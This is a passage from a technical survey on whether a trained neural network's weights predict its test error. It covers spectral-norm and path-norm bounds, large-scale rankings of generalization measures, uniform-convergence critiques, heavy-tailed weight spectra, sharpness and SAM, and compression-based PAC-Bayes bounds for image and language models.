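Here γ is a margin between output scores, and e(γ) is the share of training examples on which the correct label fails to beat every other label by more than γ. B is now the typical length of an input. The spectral complexity R depends only on the weights:

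R = (s₁ × … × s_L) × [(b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

L is the number of layers, and s_i is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. b_i is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of all units in layer i. If the network has residual connections, one can subtract the identity matrix from the weight matrix before computing b_i, so that b_i measures only how far the layer departs from copying its input.

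The product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the network can amplify a change in its input. The second factor is larger when many units in a layer carry substantial weight. Both factors come from a proof that counts noticeably different networks by replacing each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. Later layers can amplify the resulting error by at most the product of their spectral norms. A wide margin allows larger errors, so a shorter list is enough.

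According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a margin bound that ignored the weights' norms would be invalid, because scaling up the weights alone would shrink it.

A small calculation shows why the numbers are so poor. In a network with five layers of 1,024 units, where every weight matrix is a rotation and so stretches nothing, each s_i is 1 and each b_i is 1,024, which makes R about 11,450. With 60,000 training examples and a margin as large as the typical input length, the second term of the bound is about 47, which limits the error rate only to 4,700%. Trained layers also stretch some directions by a factor much larger than 1. The bound multiplies together the largest stretch of each layer, but a real input rarely lies in the most stretched direction at every layer, so the margin grows by less than that product. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still describes norm-based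 bounds as generally vacuous.

Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare training runs of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. The raw margins looked similar. When divided by the spectral complexity and input size, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels, as they should be for a network that has only memorized its training data. The product of the spectral norms kept growing during training after the gap between training and test error had leveled off, but dividing the product by the margin removed this growth.

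The bound also changes when a hidden unit is rescaled. Suppose two successive layers each have two units and the identity as their weight matrix. Multiplying the incoming weights of one unit in the first layer by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 raises the product of the two spectral norms from 1 to 100. The path norm stays the same. It combines the squared products of the weights along each path from an input to an output, and the factor of 100 cancels within each product.

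### Ranking thousands of networks

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it were larger for networks with higher test error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for about 40 measures. They chose three values for each of seven training settings, including depth, width and learning rate (the step size), and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training at about the same loss each time, so that differences in training loss would not reveal which networks had higher test error.

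They compared rankings with Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a reversed ranking. The table gives the correlation over all networks and the average correlation when only one setting varied. Dropout switches off random units during training.

| Measure | All networks | Only depth varied | Only learning rate varied | Only dropout varied |
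|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.665 | −0.762 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | 0.526 | −0.718 | −0.833 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.330 | 0.174 | −0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.049 | 0.270 |

The spectral bound did much worse than guessing. The deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product of norms. More dropout also usually reduces the gap, but it coincided with larger weights. The best measures overall used sharpness, or how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. One of them reached 0.484.

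A measure can also correlate with the gap overall but be a poor guide to choosing a particular hyperparameter. Suppose two shallow networks that differ only in learning rate have gaps of 20% and 22%, and their measures are 9 and 8. Two deep networks that also differ only in learning rate have gaps of 10% and 12%, and their measures are 4 and 3. The measure ranks all four shallow–deep pairs correctly and the other two pairs incorrectly, so its overall correlation with the gap is 0.33. This positive correlation comes entirely from depth, which affects both the measure and the gap. At either depth, choosing the learning rate with the lower measure would give the larger gap.

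Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on depth would have had a correlation of 0.362 on their networks, almost as high as the path norm's. They therefore also computed the correlation separately for each of the seven settings and averaged the results. The depth-only measure fell to 0.11 and the path norm only to 0.311, so the path norm captures more than depth.

Averages can also hide failures, so *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) looked at the worst case. It evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks. The two networks in each comparison differed in one setting, such as a depth of 2 instead of 3, and each was trained with ten random seeds to test whether the measure predicted the direction of the change in the generalization gap. Every measure got at least one comparison wrong for all seeds. Most measures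 handled changes in training-set size well, and norm-based measures did better than others when the learning rate changed. The effect of depth was hard to predict with any of them. Performance on width was hard to judge because width barely affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons stood out from random noise.

Rejecting a measure for one failure in many comparisons is harsh, and someone choosing among similar models might accept a measure that is usually right. But Dziugaite and colleagues have a reason to expect failures. The length of w has no effect on a linear classifier's labels, so it predicts error only because the training algorithm links it to the data, and a change in training can break that link.

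Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show this for the path norm. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. With gradient descent plus momentum, the path norm started near 10⁵ on small training sets and fell steadily as they added data. With the Adam optimizer at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and neither rose nor fell steadily. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought it back above 10⁵. The test error barely changed. A measure they found more reliable is based on the probability that random weights fit the training set, but it does not use the trained weights, so it can't be a way of reading them.

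### Can uniform convergence explain generalization?

The spectral bound and similar bounds rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that for most training sets, the training error is close to the true error for every classifier in some class at once. The guarantee therefore covers whichever classifier in the class training produces.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first showed that error bounds based on weight norms can grow while the test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With m training examples, the test error fell like m^(−0.43), while the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m and the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, using 16 times as much data divides the error by 3.3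 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6. These runs updated the weights after every example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

They then constructed a case in which no refinement of the norms can help. Each input to a linear classifier has a few coordinates that reveal the label and a very large number, far more than m, that contain random noise. After one pass of gradient descent from zero, the informative coordinates add 4 to every example's score. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to anything in the weights and adds almost nothing, so the score stays near 4 and the label is correct. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of those examples wrong.

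The reversed dataset is just as likely to occur as the original, since the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has a different reversed dataset. The bound must therefore allow for a classifier with a true error near 0 and an error of 100% on some dataset, which makes it nearly vacuous. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent would produce from this kind of data.

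Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in an actual network, a two-layer ReLU network trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. Its decision boundary bulged around the training points and was accurate almost everywhere else. They conjecture that trained networks in general have boundaries that are simple on a large scale but complicated on a small scale.

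The scope of this argument is disputed. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, called the claim in its title original but did not think it was correct. The proof concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and true error in both directions, but a user only needs to know that the true error isn't much larger than the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing tools, including those usually stated as one-sided, in effect give two-sided bounds. They leave open whether uniform convergence works when training explicitly penalizes large weights.

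Other papers avoid this obstacle. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, bound the trained classifier's error through a closely related substitute for which uniform convergence does work. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, consider only predictors that fit the training data exactly, so the reversed dataset, which the classifier does not fit, is no longer an objection. They show that norm-based bounds can explain why linear regression on normally distributed data may predict well even after fitting noisy training data perfectly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues more broadly that decades-old frameworks already explain much of the supposedly strange behavior of deep networks. Uniform convergence therefore remains a useful tool, but none of these papers gives a sharp estimate of an ordinary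 trained network's error from its weights.

### Why no such bound can be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general limit that does not depend on uniform convergence. If the number of training examples is at most half the VC dimension, no estimate of test error that uses only the training set and the learned classifier can be accurate for all training algorithms and all ways of labeling the inputs. In the worst cases, any such estimate is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points.

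Suppose a network can produce any labeling of 1,000 inputs, and after training on 500 of them it labels those 500 perfectly. If the true labels of the other 500 match the network's outputs, its error over all 1,000 is zero. If they are coin flips, it gets about 250 wrong, an error of about 25%. The weights and the training set are the same in both cases, so any estimate computed from them is also the same. The best compromise is an estimate of 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 points in both cases.

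Including the training algorithm in the estimate helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently rich problems, if an algorithm learns some kinds of labeling well, no estimate of its error can be accurate for every kind. In one example with 11 labels, an estimate comes within 0.45 of the true error at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip between the two possible error rates.

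Requiring a bound to be accurate on every imaginable problem is arguably too strict, since real photographs aren't labeled at random. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and they don't claim that any particular bound is loose for any particular network. They recommend specifying the data distributions or algorithms for which a bound is meant to be tight. A formula that uses only the weights must rely on an assumption, stated or not, for information about the inputs.

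Bounds have improved, mostly by using more than the largest singular value of each weight matrix. A matrix's singular values σ are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) uses all of them by summing σ^p, with p chosen for each matrix after training. At p = 0 the sum is the number of nonzero singular values, and at p = 2 it is the sum of the squared weights. On small versions of the language model BERT, the main factor in this bound grew much more slowly with depth and width than the corresponding factor in an older bound. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a bound that can be exponentially smaller than a spectral-norm bound. Both papers compare bounds with each other, which doesn't show how close any of them is to the actual gap between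 training and test error.

### Reading the spectrum of a weight matrix

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney examined the weight matrices of networks already known to work well, looked for a common pattern, and then tried to explain it with ideas from statistical physics. Their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, concerns the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. These eigenvalues are the squares of W's singular values. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and its eigenvalues are 45 and 5. If W has 1,000 columns, WᵀW has 1,000 eigenvalues, and their histogram is the layer's spectrum.

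Before training, when the weights are random, the spectrum has a known shape with a sharp upper edge. In many well-trained networks, it instead has a long tail of large eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney model the tail as a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues near λ is proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. To fit it, one chooses a starting point λ_min, takes the k eigenvalues above it, and computes

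α = 1 + k / [ln(λ₁/λ_min) + … + ln(λ_k/λ_min)]

Eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with λ_min = 1 would give α ≈ 1.96, though a real fit needs far more than four eigenvalues. The usual way to choose λ_min is to try many values and keep the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data.

WeightWatcher, an open-source program, does this for every layer without any training or test data. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), users of the theory read an α between 2 and 4 as a sign of a well-trained layer. A value above 4 suggests a layer that is still close to random, and one below 2 suggests overfitting. When α is 2 or less, the power law also has no finite average, and a few huge eigenvalues dominate the matrix.

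Shuffling the entries of a trained weight matrix generally changes its spectrum but not the average or the sum of squares of its entries. Reordering the hidden units or rescaling a whole layer leaves α unchanged, but rescaling individual units can change it.

Even so, the spectra can't determine test error. Shuffling the rows of the last layer leaves every eigenvalue the same but matches the network's scores to the wrong labels, so its accuracy collapses. When spectra do predict accuracy, they therefore depend on a regularity in how people train networks.

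In a 2021 study in *Nature Communications*, Martin and colleagues tested whether the weights of public image models predict model quality. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that several measures averaged over layers did so well, provided that only related models were compared. These measures included plain norms and α multiplied by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which combines the shape of the spectrum with its scale.

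*SETOL* (2025), short for semi-empirical theory of learning, tries to derive these measures. It treats a single layer as a student learning to imitate a teacher, a standard model in the physics of learning, and takes the teacher's properties from the trained weights. It then uses approximations from statistical physics to express the layer's quality in terms of its spectrum. This gives α a theoretical basis, but the argument covers one layer at a time and depends on approximations that may not hold for a whole trained network.

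### Tests on recent models

Wilson and colleagues offer a different derivation, from Bayesian statistics. They assume that the final layer is the smallest set of weights that fits the training targets exactly. Under that assumption, the probability that the statistical model assigns to the training data depends on the network only through the final layer's eigenvalues. Apart from a constant, their measure is

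½·ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

For the eigenvalues 45 and 5, the arithmetic mean is 25, the geometric mean is 15, and the measure is about 0.26. The measure is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal, and lower values should mean better models. So a heavier tail isn't always an improvement. In the family of spectra analyzed, each shape has an optimal heaviness.

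Among image models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the measure had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy. Wilson and colleagues also tested two families of language models and found correlations of −0.66 for six Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models (2 billion to 397 billion parameters).

The language-model results are weaker than they look. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Larger models in a family also tend to score higher, so parameter count might predict the scores just as well. The version of the measure used for language models does not, in theory, allow comparisons between models of different widths, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. Mahoney co-wrote the paper, so it is also not an independent test of the approach.

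Among image models, Wilson and colleagues found no correlation between the measure and accuracy for networks that use dropout just before the last layer, or for vision transformers. They also followed single networks during training and found correlations above 0.9 between the measure and test loss, but they set one constant using the point in training where test error was lowest. When they computed the constant from the weights alone, the correlation for image networks was poor. An engineer without test data therefore can't yet use the measure to decide when to stop training.

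*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) provides a more direct counterexample. It compares ordinary transformers with versions that replace a normalization step with a function that keeps signals within bounds. In one comparison, after training on 118 million tokens (pieces of text), 92.2% of the modified network's layers had an α below 6, the paper's limit for a power-law spectrum, compared with 63.6% of the ordinary network's layers. By the theory, the modified network should have performed better, but its loss on held-out data was 27.9% higher.

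Critics also question whether the tails follow a power law. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) cites a well-known statistical result that no test can reliably tell a power law from a log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail, without an exceptionally large sample. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), another paper from Mahoney's group, notes that a power law with an exponential cutoff can describe weight spectra more informatively. An α fitted to the wrong kind of curve may still be a useful summary, but the physics that is supposed to explain it would no longer apply.

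### Pruning and layer-by-layer training

The most practical use of spectra so far is to compare the layers of a single network. This is easier than predicting test error because the layers share the same data, optimizer and training time. Wilson and colleagues point to two examples. Zhou and colleagues (2023) used spectra to set each layer's learning rate, with higher rates for layers whose large α suggests they have learned less. Lu and colleagues (2024) used them to prune language models, removing a larger share of the weights from such layers and a smaller share from layers with heavier tails.

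In both cases, the engineer can measure the network's performance afterward, so a misleading α would only waste some computation. Someone who relied on α to approve a classifier without testing it would have no such check.

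## How precisely the weights must be stated: flatness and compression

Computers usually store each weight of a network in 16 or 32 bits, but the classifier may not need that much precision. If we can round or perturb the weights without hurting the classifier's performance, a short description is enough to specify it. Few classifiers have short descriptions, so one of them is unlikely to fit the training data by luck, and if it does fit, it should also do well on new data.

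Some researchers apply this idea by measuring how flat the training loss is around the learned weights, and others by counting the bits needed to describe the classifier. Flatness is an unreliable guide to test error, although a training method designed to seek it improves accuracy. Counting bits has produced non-vacuous guarantees for large networks, but these usually apply to a noisy or compressed version of the network, and ordinary testing gives much tighter figures.

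### Why flat minima need fewer digits

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) credits papers from 1993 and 1997 with the argument that flat minima take less information to describe and should therefore generalize better. Suppose the training loss near its minimum w* is ½h(w − w*)², where h is the curvature, and we can tolerate a loss increase of 0.01. If h = 2, the weight can be off by up to 0.1. Locating it that precisely between −1 and 1 means choosing one of 10 intervals, which takes about 3.3 bits. If h = 20,000, the weight can be off by only up to 0.001, and choosing one of 1,000 intervals takes about 10 bits.

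With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix called the Hessian, which contains the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Researchers use either number to measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness. If we add random noise of standard deviation ρ to every weight at a minimum, the loss rises on average by about ½ρ² times the trace. Another common measure of sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the trained weights.

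### The rescaling problem

Rescaling a hidden unit can change all of these measures without changing the classifier's output, so none of them is a property of the classifier. For example, if the unit a·ReLU(wx) is trained on a single example with x = 1 and a target output of 6, using the loss ½(aw − 6)², every positive pair with aw = 6 is a minimum. At each minimum, the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian of the loss both equal w² + a². The two equivalent settings from the first section, w = 2 with a = 3 and w = 200 with a = 0.03, have a sharpness of 13 and slightly over 40,000 respectively.

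Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at a minimum as large as one likes, unless the Hessian there is zero. Every such network that generalizes well therefore has equally good copies that are arbitrarily sharp. Measuring the volume of the surrounding region with nearly the same loss doesn't help, because the equivalent settings extend without limit and make this volume infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero.

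Gradient descent does not rescale units arbitrarily, so sharpness could still be informative about networks straight out of training. But two training methods may leave the units at different scales, and a difference in sharpness would then partly reflect those scales.

In reply, Kwon and colleagues proposed adaptive sharpness in 2021, which allows each weight to change only in proportion to its own size. The worst-case version is

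largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w), with |δ_i| ≤ ρ·|w_i| for every weight i

If ρ is 1%, the product aw in the example can rise from 6 to at most 6 × 1.01² ≈ 6.12, which raises the loss by 0.0073, whether w is 2 or 200. Rescaling a unit multiplies each of its weights and that weight's permitted disturbance by the same factor, so the measure stays the same.

Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a positive constant also leaves its labels unchanged, but it changes adaptive sharpness. If the classifier makes no training errors, adaptive sharpness shrinks toward zero as the scores grow. Dividing the scores by their spread before computing the loss can correct for this.

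### Does adaptive sharpness predict test error?

Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness measures predicted the generalization gap of small convolutional networks better than norms did. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, 2023) repeated the test with adaptive sharpness and larger, newer models, and mostly found no useful relation.

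Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. A second comparison used 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, nearly all of them trained further on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the best of these on ordinary photographs, and the flatter ones did worse on sketches and other unusual images. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

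Many of the ImageNet models had not fully fitted their training data, which might have obscured a relation. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and considered only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among residual networks trained with the same kind of data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter ones had lower test error. But across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. For vision transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

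Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, since larger steps led to flatter minima. Large steps can help a network trained from scratch but can damage a model like CLIP, whose earlier training on a much larger dataset gave it features that also work on unusual images.

A simple model suggests that no version of sharpness can work for all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider a linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable choice of scaling, its average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. The coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter than (2, 2, 2, 2) by the average-case measure, because they sum to 4 rather than 8, but sharper by the worst-case measure, because their largest value is 4 rather than 2. The average-case measure is the better guide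 if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better if all of them matter a little, but the weights don't show which is true.

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) question the premise that a good classifier needs little precision. When they moved the classes closer together in artificial two-class problems, the trained networks became sharper but still classified everything correctly. A narrow gap between classes requires a precisely placed boundary, and so more precise weights. On CIFAR-10 and other image datasets, they used sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling whole layers, and found that data augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) often led to sharper minima and better test accuracy. Among networks trained without such aids, flatness still correlated with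 a smaller generalization gap. Someone comparing networks would therefore need to know how each was trained before interpreting its sharpness.

### Sharpness-aware training

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned flatness into a training goal. Their method, SAM, minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, not the loss at the weights themselves. Each step has three parts:

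1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w.
2. Move uphill to w + ρ·g/‖g‖, which is approximately the worst point within distance ρ, and compute the gradient there.
3. Return to w and take an ordinary training step using that second gradient.

A step of SAM therefore takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, SAM lowered the test error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6%. On ImageNet, a 152-layer network had an error of 19.2% after 100 epochs with SAM, compared with 20.3% after 200 epochs of ordinary training, which requires about the same computation. The benefit was largest with mislabeled data. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, test accuracy was 77.9% with SAM and 26.2% with ordinary training.

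It is less clear whether SAM works because it finds flatter minima. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian from about 24 to 1. But that measure is sensitive to rescaling, and Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM often led to sharper minima by their measures.

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) gives stronger evidence that flatness can't be the whole explanation. Wen, Li and Ma studied two-layer ReLU networks on inputs made of d values, each −1 or 1, where the correct label is the product of the first two values. If the hidden units have no bias terms, all the flattest networks that fit a large enough training set also do well on new inputs.

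With bias terms added, however, one of the flattest networks gives every training example its own hidden unit, memorizes the labels, and fails on every new input. In experiments with this architecture, networks trained with SAM also failed to generalize. When Wen and colleagues instead added a simplified form of layer normalization, SAM found flat networks that generalized. Flat networks that only memorize still existed, so something other than flatness must have led training to the ones that generalized.

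*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves similar limits for convex problems. A variant of SAM always reaches a flat minimum on these problems, but on some of them that minimum generalizes worse than the one ordinary gradient descent finds. SAM itself can end at a minimum that isn't flat. Engineers can still use SAM and test the resulting network, but they can't infer low test error from flatness alone.

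### A guarantee from the number of bits

Unlike flatness, a short description leads directly to a theorem. Suppose that someone fixes a code before seeing the training data, and that the code uses strings of B bits to name classifiers. It can name at most 2^B of them. For any one of these classifiers, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the error on n random training examples falls short of the true error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). The probability that this happens for at least one of the 2^B classifiers is then at most 2^B·e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

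test error ≤ training error + √((B·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

This is a uniform convergence guarantee, so it covers whichever classifier training selects. The table shows the size of the added term for 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05.

| Length of the description | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.005 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.24 |
| 173,000 bits | 1.00 |
| 32 million bits (a million 32-bit weights) | 13.6 |

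The first row describes ordinary testing. If the classifier is chosen before anyone looks at the 60,000 examples, no bits are needed to identify it, and the measured error is accurate to within half a percentage point. The bound in the last row is vacuous. To get a useful bound for a network with a million weights from 60,000 examples, one has to describe the network in fewer than 0.18 bits per weight.

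The descriptions can differ in length. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) explain in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* that one can choose any probability distribution P over classifiers, called a prior, and give each classifier h a code of log₂(1/P(h)) bits. The prior must not depend on the training data, but it can favor simple classifiers, which then get shorter codes and tighter bounds.

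PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a classifier that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. The relative entropy KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from the prior P, replaces the term B·ln 2. If any weights in a large, flat region will work, we don't need the bits that would specify which ones to use, so a wide Q has a smaller KL term than a narrow one. Flatness therefore tightens the bound for the same reason a short description does.

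### From noisy digits to compressed image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They replaced each trained weight with a bell curve centered on its value, then used gradient descent to adjust the centers and widths to minimize the bound. They centered the prior on the random initial weights.

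One network had 471,000 weights and a test error of 1.8%. Its noisy version had a relative entropy of 5,144 nats, or 0.016 bits per weight (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound on the noisy version's error was 16.1%. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the noisy networks' error measured on held-out images was about 3%. Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels. Its relative entropy was 39 times larger, and the bound was vacuous.

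Lotfi and colleagues instead compress the network as they train it. They write its weights as

θ = θ₀ + M·v

where θ₀ is a random starting point, M is a fixed random matrix, and v is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only v. Anyone with the same random-number generator can recreate θ₀ and M, so the description mainly has to specify v. During training, they also round the entries of v to a small set of values and give the most common values the shortest codes. For example, if v has 1,000 entries with seven possible values and an average code of 2 bits per entry, their formula gives a total of 2,184 bits. By the simple bound above, that adds about 12 percentage points for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A longer v fits the data better but takes more bits, so they look for the length with the lowest bound.

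This produced error bounds of 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. The best earlier bounds were 21.7%, 90.0% and 96.5%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the 93.5% bound is informative, but only slightly.

Lotfi and colleagues could lower the three bounds to 1.4%, 16.6% and 40.9% by using part of the training data to choose the prior. But they show that this adds little to ordinary testing, since training a network on that part of the data and testing it on the rest gives a guarantee of about the same quality. They consider the weaker bounds more informative because those depend only on how far the network can be compressed.

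The weaker bounds also change in sensible ways. Shuffling the images' pixels made networks less compressible, while starting from a network pretrained on other data made them more compressible. Architectures that treat all rotations alike gave better bounds for rotated digits.

### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, whose labels are the tokens that could come next. Its loss is usually measured in nats per token. Assigning equal probability to 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 11 nats, so a bound above that is vacuous.

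Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They counted each document as one training example. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the models had to be compressed more than a hundredfold. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that this compression severely degraded the models' performance. In a 2024 follow-up, Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead of documents, which makes n far larger.

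Finzi and colleagues improved the token-based bound by making its main term grow in direct proportion to the number of bits per training token, rather than with the square root of that number. This is better when there is less than one bit per token. In a typical case they give, there are 20 training tokens per parameter and each parameter is rounded to 3 bits, which works out to 0.15 bits per token. The bound then exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats. Of this, 1.2 comes from the main term, 0.5 from a correction that prevents extreme losses on single tokens, and the rest from rounding and from variation in the loss. If the training loss is 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats. That corresponds to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with 7 for the training loss and 50,000 for random guessing.

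They also evaluated the bound with 4 bits per parameter on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The bound improved with model size, but they had to exclude the largest model because rounding had damaged it. The bound covers the prediction of single tokens in contexts taken from the training data, not the quality of generated text.

Rounding every parameter to the same number of bits makes the description grow with the network, even if a larger network has learned something just as simple. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how to train the network. A student model generates many candidate training texts, and a teacher model, trained on real data, picks one for the student to learn from. The description records only the teacher's pick at each step, which takes very few bits where the two models already agree.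 Anyone with the student's starting weights and the list of picks can repeat the training exactly.

For language models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the resulting descriptions take about 1 bit per parameter. They give better error bounds than 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no damage. At equal loss, larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones. The method also predicted overfitting when Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The bound was lowest after about one pass and then rose.

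One can't compute this description from a finished network's weights alone, because it requires a special training run that takes about 2.3 times the computation of an ordinary one. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends compression bounds to training in which a model learns from automatically checked answers. Standard bounds don't apply there because the model's own behavior influences which data it sees.

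### What a compression bound leaves open

A compression bound applies to the network that the short description produces, which is often not the one people use. Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee covers a network with noisy weights, Finzi and colleagues' covers one with rounded weights, and Qiu and colleagues' covers the student network rather than the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) stresses that such a bound need not hold for the original network. If the compressed version is accurate enough, an engineer could deploy it so that the bound applies to the network in use.

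Zhang and Louis raise a related objection to the image bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The compressed networks have a much higher training error than the originals, and accepting that error helps make the bounds tight. Zhang and Louis also found that the relative entropy hardly changes as the training set grows. They argue that the bound therefore reflects the quality of the compression scheme more than why the original network generalizes.

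A bound also doesn't explain why training finds a compressible network. The theorem shows only that any network that fits its training data and has a short description will do well on new data. Networks trained on random labels also fit their data but don't have short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues can estimate from the training curve how much information a model has absorbed, but they acknowledge that they can't explain why the amount is so small.

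### The local learning coefficient

There is a way to define flatness that rescaling can't affect. Instead of asking how large the region of good weights is, one asks how quickly it shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings close to a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at that minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the basic relation, which holds as ε approaches zero:

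V(ε) ∼ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings can give the same function. The full formula also contains a power of log ε, which matters less.

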